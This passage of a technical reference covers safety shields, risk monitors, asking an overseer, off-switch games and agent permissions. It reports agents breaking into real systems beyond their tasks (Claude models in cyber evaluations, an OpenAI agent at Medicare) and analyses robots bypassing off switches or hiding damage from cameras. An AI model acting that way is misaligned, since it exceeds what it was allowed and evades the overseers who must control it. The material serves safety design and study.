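The underlying ordinary shield allows some risk. It permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of further steps is at most $\lambda$, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, over a run of $n'$ steps,

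$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le 1 - (1-\lambda)^{n'}$$

The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action. It also assumes perfect perception, so it covers the ordinary shield but not the conformal one. Scarbro and colleagues leave a similar guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

Even with perfect perception, the bound is weak unless $\lambda$ is tiny. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state is 41% over 5 steps and 96% over 30. Keeping the bound below 1% over 30 steps requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.0003. The real risk may be much lower than the bound, but the proof doesn't establish that.

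In the case study, a simulated wheeled robot stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues divided its position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. They collected 5,500 images and used 825 of them (15%) for calibration. They set the probability that the set contains the true state at 95%, 99% or 99.5%, and $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They then used a model checker, software that calculates probabilities from a formal model, to analyse the robot's behaviour over up to 30 steps.

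With the conformal shield, the robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's best guess. At the 95% setting, it also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew so large that the shield often permitted no action, and the robot completed fewer runs. The 99.5% setting is also based on little data, since half a percent of 825 images is only about four.

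### When the shield changes what the agent sees

A shield makes calibration harder because it changes where the agent goes. If the calibration images come from a robot that wandered at random, but the shielded robot spends most of its time near the centre line, the two robots see different mixtures of images and the 95% figure may no longer hold. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) removes this problem by estimating the camera's error rates separately for each state, because the chance of misreading an image taken in cell 3 doesn't depend on how often the robot visits cell 3.

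They also want to avoid the strictness of the belief support. A neural network may occasionally mistake almost any state for almost any other. A reading then rules out almost nothing, and a shield that has to allow for every possible state may block nearly everything. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use probabilities, but don't treat the estimated error rates as exact. Their shield permits action $a$ only if

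$$\min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{s} b(s)\,\chi(s,a) \ge \beta$$

Here $\chi(s,a)$ is 1 if a shield that knew the state would permit $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability that such a shield would permit the action. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains every belief that fits the observations and the uncertain error rates, and $\beta$ is the required probability.

On the five-cell row, suppose the robot is equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 3 before the camera reports "cell 2". The camera gives this report 95% of the time when the robot is in cell 2. In tests, it gave the same report for 4 of 100 images taken in cell 3. If the true error rate is exactly 4%, the chance that the robot is in cell 3 is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, and a shield with $\beta = 0.95$ permits "right". But 4 errors in 100 images are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. At that rate, the chance is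 about 9.5%, so the shield blocks "right". With 400 errors in 10,000 images, the plausible upper limit on the error rate is about 4.4%, and the shield permits "right". More test images thus let the shield permit more actions under the same safety requirement.

Scarbro and Mangal report that their shields and variants of them improved safety over earlier methods in four test problems, including the taxiway. The version with the guarantee worked on the smaller models but was too slow for the largest. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of bounding them all, could handle larger models but doesn't have the same guarantee.

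### Losing sight of an obstacle

A car may be able to see an obstacle now and lose it a moment later, for example because its perception software fails. If it has planned to pass a cat by watching which way the cat runs, it may lose sight of the cat when it is already too close to stop. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, treat this as a game between the car and the obstacle. The car has to commit to a whole manoeuvre without seeing the obstacle again. The obstacle can see the car throughout and tries to hit it. The value of the game is

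$$V = \max_{\text{car's manoeuvre}}\;\min_{\text{obstacle's motion}}\;\min_{0 \le t \le T} d(t)$$

where $d(t)$ is the separation between them beyond what would count as a collision, and $T$ is how long the car may have to manage without seeing. If $V$ is zero or more, the car has a manoeuvre that is safe whatever the obstacle does.

To solve the game, Laine and colleagues first compute the obstacle's reachable set, then find the starting positions from which the car can avoid that whole set at every moment. These positions make up the "eyes-closed safety kernel". While the car can detect the obstacle, it may drive freely inside the kernel. If it stops detecting the obstacle or is about to leave the kernel, it switches to the safe manoeuvre.

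The example has a car with a top speed of 4 and an obstacle with a top speed of 3, in unstated units, over 5 seconds. The car can also turn faster than the obstacle. It can escape from almost anywhere, except when it is heading towards the obstacle and is too close to turn away. Stopping doesn't help in this game, because the obstacle would drive into the car.

The result depends on the car being faster than the obstacle. If the obstacle were faster by 1 metre per second, the car would need a head start of at least 5 metres to stay safe for 5 seconds and 60 metres to stay safe for a minute. No head start would keep it safe indefinitely. Assuming that every obstacle is a pursuer therefore suits pedestrians and cats better than motorway traffic, where the designer would have to assume that other drivers won't deliberately hit the car.

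The car must also detect the loss immediately, which Laine and colleagues assume it does. A designer could allow for a known delay by enlarging the area where the obstacle might be when the manoeuvre begins, but that doesn't help with a failure the car never detects. Uber's test car in Tempe reported no sensor failure while it was misclassifying Elaine Herzberg, so nothing would have prompted it to switch.

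### Estimating risk instead of blocking actions

Some agents are too complicated to shield action by action. A monitor can still estimate the risk and raise an alarm that triggers a fallback, such as a go-around. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) learn the monitor's model from simulated runs. They give each transition between hidden states a range of probabilities, which narrows as more data arrive. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those ranges.

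Suppose a vehicle near a runway will move to either a safe position or a dangerous one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. If the learned probability of the dangerous position is between 10% and 30%, the monitor reports 30%. With an alarm threshold of 20%, it raises the alarm, whereas a monitor that used a single estimate of 15% would not.

If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, this monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with a perfect model and the same limited observations. Skurka and colleagues compared several monitors in a simulated landing with vehicles crossing the runway. The rates below are averages over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1, so they are useful for comparing the monitors but don't show how well any of them would perform at a sensible threshold.

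| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 |
| Ranges of probabilities | 0.713 | 0.174 |
| Regression, without a model | 0.748 | 0.165 |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 |

The monitor with ranges was very close to the ideal one, but slightly more cautious. The neural monitor missed far fewer dangers but raised about three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to the neural monitor being designed for systems without random behaviour.

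In a second simulation, in which one robot tracks another, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities understated the risk in almost half of the test runs. Most of the errors were small, but they became large in a model built to contain very rare situations. The single-value monitor had too little data on those situations to estimate their risk, and sometimes rated a high risk as low. The cautious monitor overstated the risk there because its probability ranges stayed wide. Overstating risk is safer than understating it, but the operator has to accept extra alarms.

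### What the proofs leave out

Each proof here covers only the hazards included in its model. Suppose that "right" moves the robot three cells once in a thousand moves. From cell 2, a three-cell move ends in the drop, but a shield built for moves of one or two cells still permits "right" there. Using ranges of probabilities doesn't help, because the model doesn't include the three-cell move at all. Skurka and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by withholding some relevant variables from the learner. Their guarantee no longer applied, and in one board-game test the cautious monitor understated the risk in a significant number of runs.

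Sensors can also change after testing. If fog raises the camera's error rate in cell 3 from 4% to 20%, the true rate is far outside the range estimated from clear images, and Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee no longer holds. A shield based on the belief support doesn't depend on error rates, so more frequent errors don't invalidate it. But it fails badly if fog causes an error that the model lists as impossible. For example, if the robot is in cell 3 and the camera reports "cell 2", the update removes cell 3 from the set of possible positions. The shield then permits "right" as if the robot's position were certain. A designer can reduce this danger by listing more errors as possible, but the sets then get larger and the shield permits fewer actions.

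A shield that blocks every action doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent must still do something next. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent might take another reading, halt, continue straight ahead or alert a person, but their proof covers none of these. On a taxiway, halting may be safe enough. If an agent can't halt safely, the model needs to include a fallback so that the shield can keep that fallback reachable. Frequent blocking also tempts operators to turn the shield off, and in Carr and colleagues' tests, suddenly turning it off led to violations in hundreds of episodes, even after training.

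The amount of computation required limits how much detail a model can have. Laine and colleagues solve their game on a grid of positions, speeds or angles. With 100 points in each dimension, three dimensions need a million grid points and six need a trillion. Their car and obstacle have three dimensions each, but the problem is the same wherever the obstacle starts, so they could solve it in three dimensions instead of six. Looking up the answer while driving then takes milliseconds. The computation for Skurka and colleagues' largest model, with 21,520 states, didn't finish within 12 hours. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by using smaller sub-shields to limit how many states the belief support can contain.

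Designers can sometimes avoid most of the difficulty by making sure that the agent can always see what its safety depends on. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) describes a delivery drone that works with a balloon. The drone doesn't know its exact location in the city, but it always knows its position relative to the balloon. It must avoid hitting the balloon and stay within range of it, so its safety depends only on what it can see. The researchers can therefore compute every safe action as if nothing were hidden, and uncertainty about the drone's location affects only how efficiently it delivers. Designers can often ensure that a drone knows its distance from its own base station, but they can't ensure that an agent will always see a child behind a parked car.

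## When should an agent look again or ask?

An agent that can't observe something its safety depends on can sometimes find out by reading another sensor or asking its overseer. Both take time or other resources, so neither is worth doing unless the answer could change what the agent does.

Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't. The agent estimates a 0.01 probability that the action is unsafe, and asking the overseer brings a loss of 0.1.

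| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 | −9.01 |
| Refrain | – | 0 |
| Ask a perfect overseer, then act if approved | 0.99 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.89 |

If the overseer misses a share $m$ of hazards, the value of asking falls to $0.89 - 10m$. This reaches zero at $m = 0.089$, so refraining is better than asking if the overseer misses more than about 9% of hazards. Wrong refusals matter much less. If the overseer refuses a tenth of safe actions, the value of asking falls by only about 0.1.

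The more dangerous an action is, the more reliable the overseer must be. With an overseer who misses 5% of hazards, asking is the best option while the hazard probability is between about 0.0001 and 0.018. Below that range, the burden of asking outweighs the harm it would prevent, so the agent should act without asking. Above it, the agent should refrain even if the overseer would approve. The burden can also grow when many agents ask at once, as Waymo's cars did at San Francisco's dark traffic signals.

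The same arithmetic applies to sensors. If a sensor has 90% coverage and no false alarms, acting only after a quiet reading has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, even if the reading takes no time or effort. Requiring a second, independent quiet reading raises that to 0.89, but a second reading with the same blind spot leaves it at −0.01.

### Choosing where to look

A monitor may have more sensors than it can read at once. Active perception means choosing each observation for what it is likely to reveal. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, train a monitor to choose the readings that most reduce uncertainty about whether danger is coming. This can take fewer readings than tracking everything accurately. If a robot and an obstacle are at opposite ends of a building, the monitor doesn't need the exact position of either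 one.

Let $q$ be the monitor's probability that the robot will fail within the next $k$ steps. Its uncertainty about this is the entropy

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when $q$ is 0.5 and zero when the monitor is certain either way. Training minimises the average entropy over a run plus a penalty for using the sensors.

In the simulation, a robot carries a sensitive chemical between two laboratories, through a pedestrian area of 45 locations where two obstacles move at random. It fails if it hits an obstacle or visits the laboratories in the wrong order. The monitor can't observe the robot or the obstacles directly. At each of 30 steps it may query one of ten proximity sensors, which together cover 34 locations and have a 15% false-negative rate. The penalty is 5 for keeping a sensor on, 10 for switching, and zero for making no query.

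The table gives Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Zero is perfect.

| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained monitor | Full view of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Udupa and Fu tested a trained monitor at five forecast lengths. It closed 69% to 75% of the gap in forecast quality between random querying and a full view, and incurred a 12% to 15% lower penalty for sensor use than random querying. When sensor use was penalized more heavily, the monitor's penalty was about 73% lower than random querying's, and its forecasts were still better.

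Random querying is easy to beat, though. A simple rule, such as reading the sensor nearest the robot's expected position, would have been a harder test. The monitor also had the correct probabilities for how everything moved and how often the sensors failed. It only made forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions its warnings would have prevented.

Entropy also doesn't measure what is at stake. In the opening example, a perfect answer is worth 0.99 when the hazard probability is 0.01, but only 0.5 when it is 0.5, because half the time the answer is "don't". Entropy is about twelve times higher at 0.5, so a monitor that ranked queries by entropy and could resolve only one would choose the less valuable one. For rare but severe hazards, designers should rank queries by how much they improve the decision.

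### Learning from a mentor

An answer can also help the agent next time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why trial and error isn't enough. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It needs a mentor, an overseer who can show it what to do.

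*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of a very large set of possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they account for a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, it lets a mentor choose. It also defers at random times when it estimates that the mentor would do much better.

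Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before. If the event does happen, the mentor probably chose the action that first caused it. The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that is identical until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, the agent's observations fit both models equally well, so the second model's probability relative to the true model doesn't change. If the pessimism parameter $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second model. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

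The chance that this protection fails is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the probability the agent initially gave the twin. If $w$ is 0.001, keeping the bound at 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999.

Unlike a shield, this agent doesn't need a designer to describe the hazard, but the true world and the mentor's policy must be among the possibilities it considers. A program must also be able to recognise the hazard within set computing limits, and true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The agent avoids useful novelties as well as harmful ones until the mentor has tried them. In the long run it performs at least about as well as the mentor and its probability of asking falls to zero, but the theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. Nobody can run the full calculation for a complex world.

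### How many questions?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do give a rate. At each step their agent sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks the mentor. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in that situation, and $\pi(x)$ the mentor's choice. The agent never sees $\mu$, because in practice people learn whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The key assumption is that advice transfers between similar situations:

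$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Using the mentor's advice from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the chance of safety by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

Even this isn't enough in general. If a line is divided into many short sections and a coin toss decides which action is safe in each, advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

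They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, occasionally asking the mentor questions to train it. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the planned number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

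The share can fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the 2024 bound on questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The 2025 paper improves this to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps would give:

| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 questions | 32,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

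With ten numbers, even the better bound on the share of questions halves only when the run is about 4 million times as long. A real agent might ask far less often than these upper limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The 2025 paper also extends the result to worlds where actions have lasting effects. There the agent must earn reward as well as stay safe, and its average reward per step approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

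Both results depend on the agent recognising an unfamiliar situation. Uber's software in Tempe classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, and an agent making that mistake might find the situation familiar. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it would offer little protection if the mentor gave orders like the ones at Urda. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if there is no mentor for it who is almost always safe.

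The guarantee in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) depends on mentors in the same way. The agent hands control to a mentor when a simple catastrophic event first occurs, but the guarantee holds only if mentors never cause such an event themselves. The paper also notes that a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop a successor the agent has already created.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor. The agent can abstain and receive 0, or commit, which can earn at most 1 but has no limit on losses. An agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, and no agent can learn safely if every situation is far from anything it knows. Plaut's algorithm therefore commits only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which lets it learn gradually outwards from familiar cases.

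### A missing penalty is not zero

Learning agents normally receive a reward or penalty after each action. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies monitored Markov decision processes, in which that feedback is sometimes unavailable. A separate monitor, with its own states and penalties, determines whether the agent receives the reward as a number or only the symbol $\bot$, meaning "unobservable". The agent has to maximise the true total, including the rewards it can't see. Asking a person for feedback can be one of its actions.

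Suppose a delivery robot can save time worth 1 by crossing a flower bed, but each crossing does damage worth 5, so its true value is −4. A camera reports the damage on only one crossing in ten. If the robot records the other nine as zero damage, it calculates an average value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and keeps crossing. If it averages the damage over only the reported crossings, it gets the correct value of −4, provided those crossings are typical.

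The mistake has a worse effect if the robot can choose between a filmed bed and an unfilmed one. Crossing the filmed bed appears to be worth −4 and crossing the unfilmed bed +1, so the robot learns to do its damage where no camera is running, even if nobody gave it a goal of hiding anything.

Missing rewards also mislead agents that explore by assuming the best about whatever they haven't tested. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, a corridor has a small coin nearby and a large coin farther away. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent keeps taking the nearer coin, because nothing corrects its high estimate of that coin's value unless it presses the button. The paper's remedy is to deliberately try whatever the agent has tried least often. This works for coins, but in an environment with an irreparable hazard,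 it would eventually lead the agent into that hazard ("Hell").

Some rewards can never be observed. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if none of its rewards can ever be observed. For less extreme cases, it describes an earlier remedy where the agent estimates missing rewards from the ones it has seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead defines the best policy by its worst case when some rewards stay hidden. This approach keeps the robot out of an unfilmed bed if it knows that crossing the bed might do damage worth 5.

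### Why an agent might accept being switched off

So far the agent has asked because it wanted information. An overseer also wants it to obey when the answer is "stop". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent has its own reason to do so. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. It wants whatever the human wants, but doesn't know the value $U$ of its action to the human. The human does know, and permits the action only if $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, while the better of the other two choices is worth $\max(E[U],0)$, and

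$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

With the opening numbers and no penalty for asking, waiting is worth 0.99, acting is worth −9.01, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot is certain about $U$, it gains nothing by waiting.

The robot has less incentive to wait for the human if the human makes mistakes or the robot is overconfident. Suppose the robot puts the hazard probability at 0.00005 when it is 0.01, and expects the human to refuse a tenth of safe actions. It then values acting at 0.95 and waiting at 0.90, so it bypasses the human, even though acting is worth −9.01 at the true probability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows how the robot chooses for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

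*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two further objections. First, if the robot has another source for the same information, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Second, Ryan Carey has shown that a robot with wrong starting beliefs about the human's values or rationality can still resist correction.

### Same goals, different information

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a robot with exactly the human's goals may still do better by not waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational.

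In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

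Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the human must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. Over the four cases, the human and assistant average (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for the human's decision only when the code is modern. The legacy cases give payoffs of 3 and −1. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which gives payoffs of 0 and 5. The average is 7/4, the best the pair can do without talking, so an assistant that serves the human perfectly sometimes bypasses her off switch.

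If the assistant could first tell her the code type, she could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. An agent should therefore send the evidence with the question. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything relevant that it knows, without lowering the average payoff.

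Partial improvements in what the human knows or what the assistant can tell her can backfire by making the assistant wait less. In a variant of the game with three versions, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait for one type of code and run the other without asking. Because it waits only for the first type, she can tell which code she is deciding about, which makes the full version number useful to her. In other examples, letting the assistant send a richer but still limited message also makes it wait less.

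An agent's decision to ask can inform its overseer, but only if the agent asks selectively. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and overseeing in its model. In one of its simple cases, an agent that asks about everything gives the overseer no clue which proposals are bad. The overseer may then stop good ones too, and both sides incur penalties for the extra questions. Approval prompts in software can cause the same problem.

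### When the agent's goals may be wrong

Garber and colleagues assume that the agent and the human share one payoff, so bypassing the human in the file example is good for her by definition. The result therefore doesn't support letting an agent with doubtful goals do the same. They add that even a shared payoff may leave out part of what the human cares about. Their model also covers only a single decision and assumes that human feedback is free and rational.

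The result shows that good goals don't guarantee deference, so an overseer can't conclude from a bypassed switch that the agent's goals are bad. Waiting doesn't prove that the goals are good either, because an agent with bad goals may wait when it expects approval. The incentive to defer in the original game comes from wanting to serve the human, so it doesn't protect against an agent with bad goals.

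A designer who can't verify the agent's goals can require it to wait anyway. In the file example, waiting loses 0.75 per request if the goals are right. If wrong goals would cause a loss of 1,000 that the human would have prevented, requiring the agent to wait is better on average once the chance of wrong goals exceeds about 1 in 1,300. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proposal by Nayebi that creates such a requirement by ranking the agent's objectives in strict order, so that the agent's deference doesn't depend on its being uncertain about what the human wants.

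Sending the evidence could remove the 0.75 loss, but an agent with wrong goals might report modern code as legacy. The human would then need her own way to check the code, such as a compatibility test that the agent can't alter.

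## What may a software agent do where its monitors have gaps?

In 2026 two leading AI developers each discovered that their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems weeks or months earlier. No monitor at either company caught this at the time.

### What nobody was watching

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures their hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model plays an attacker in a made-up scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such exercises in which models got into real organisations' systems instead. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models also ran without the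 monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products, so the missing isolation was supposed to be almost the only safeguard.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name, including several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems, which installed a harmful software package it had published | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
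| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The false statement in the prompt ruled out the true state, just as a camera error does when a shield's model lists that error as impossible. When automatic scanners began installing its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

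The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began reviewing its stored transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Like Adif's voltage log, the evidence was available before anyone looked at it, in this case for roughly three months. Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six.

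The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Only PyPI, the public registry for Python software, responded quickly. Its security systems removed the package after about an hour.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs OpenAI's case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent was working on a harmless request to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

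OpenAI presumably assumed that a research task would stay within public data. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, so it had known about the incident for 29 of the 83 days before the warning. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it nearly 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will also investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

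At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised and promised immediate notification and additional monitoring while the company trains new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Sometimes nobody has told an agent its limits. OpenAI describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how it was allowed to use it. While looking for a way into a simulated target, the model used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside companies. The institute says the missing instructions may have contributed to this behavior.

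### The parts of a permission

Suppose a company wants an agent to merge 10,000 pairs of duplicate customer records. The agent's permission needs several parts, because each part limits a different kind of mistake.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the rights the job needs, such as access to the customer table but not to payroll. Agents can go beyond what the job needs while trying to help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it.

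Refusal by default means that the agent may not do anything its permission doesn't cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's automatic checks treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The rule came partly from experience. When a user asked an agent to “clean up old branches” (parallel versions of the code), it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on the local machine. Similarly, Gooch's rule for Reading station required a train to stay out unless it had a signal to enter.

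If permissions to read and write are separate, an agent can be allowed to read widely but change little. Claude Code lets its agent read and search files freely. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps the old text. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web access, go through a check. But reading is safe only if the agent is entitled to the information and keeps it where it belongs. At Medicare, the main problem was what the agent read. The agent also had no need to write anything, so a read-only permission would have forbidden the test file.

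If a permission expires, nobody has to withdraw it. The timers in an ETCS movement authority work this way. The record-merging permission could end at 5 p.m. or after 10,000 merges, whichever comes first. People often grant software much longer permissions than that. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

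Checking again just before acting catches changes made since the approval. Before each merge, the agent should confirm that nobody has edited either record since then. A database can do that check and the write as one indivisible operation, so that neither record can change between them. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that might discard it, and checks whether an upload's destination is public.

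Approval should depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies, academics and civil society, uses both criteria in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. By real-time failure detection it means automated monitoring that flags problems as an agent works, then halts it or alerts a person. The need for such monitoring rises with three factors:

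- **Stakes.** Handling sensitive data or altering critical code ranks high, and scheduling or summarising ranks low.
- **Reversibility.** Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.
- **Affordances**, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed procedure.

The group recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself, and that poorly calibrated monitoring either overwhelms people or misses critical failures. It gives work in a test environment as an example of a reversible action, but that holds only if the environment is really sealed, and Anthropic's wasn't.

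For the customer database, the grading might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two records and keep both originals | Yes, while the originals exist | Automatic, up to a limit |
| Delete the originals | No | A person approves a named list |
| Email a customer | No | A person checks the first few, then a small limit applies |
| Pay a refund | Usually not | A person checks the recipient and amount |

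### How many actions before a halt?

The limits in such a permission can come from a stopping margin, as a train's speed does. The formula here is this reference's own construction, by analogy with the distance a vehicle covers before its brakes act. If an agent completes $r$ actions a second, the monitor takes $t_d$ seconds to detect a problem, and halting the agent takes another $t_h$ seconds, then the number of actions it completes before it halts is

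$$N = r\,(t_d + t_h)$$

An agent that makes 2 writes a second would complete 130 before it stops if detection takes 60 seconds and halting takes 5. Ten such agents working in parallel would complete 1,300. Any queued actions that the halt doesn't cancel add to these totals.

Suppose the company can tolerate only 20 wrong merges. It could slow the agent to about 0.31 writes a second (20/65), which would lengthen the job from 83 minutes to about 9 hours. It could also cap each batch at 20 merges and make the agent wait until the monitor reports that the batch is good. Each batch would take 10 seconds to write and 60 to check, so the job would take 9.7 hours.

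The batches are slightly slower but much safer. If the monitor crashes, an agent that needs a positive report stops after at most 20 merges, whereas an agent with only a speed limit keeps writing. Track circuits work on the same principle, showing a section as occupied when the battery dies. With a faster, 5-second check, the batches would take about 2 hours.

Staging, which means doing the work in progressively larger batches, suits errors that affect only some records. The agent could merge 10 pairs, then 100, then 1,000, then the rest, with a check after each batch. If 1% of merges go wrong, there is a 90% chance that the first 10 include no bad merges. That chance falls to 33% after 110 merges and almost zero after 1,110. If the job stops at the first check that finds a bad merge, it will have made about four bad merges on average, compared with about 100 in a full run.

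This assumes that the monitor would detect the problem. If the monitor does not cover a hazard, $t_d$ is the time until somebody notices it by other means. If that took 54 days, as it may have at OpenAI, an agent making 2 writes a second could complete over 9 million writes. Even with a good monitor, the whole job needs a fixed limit, because the limit works without detection.

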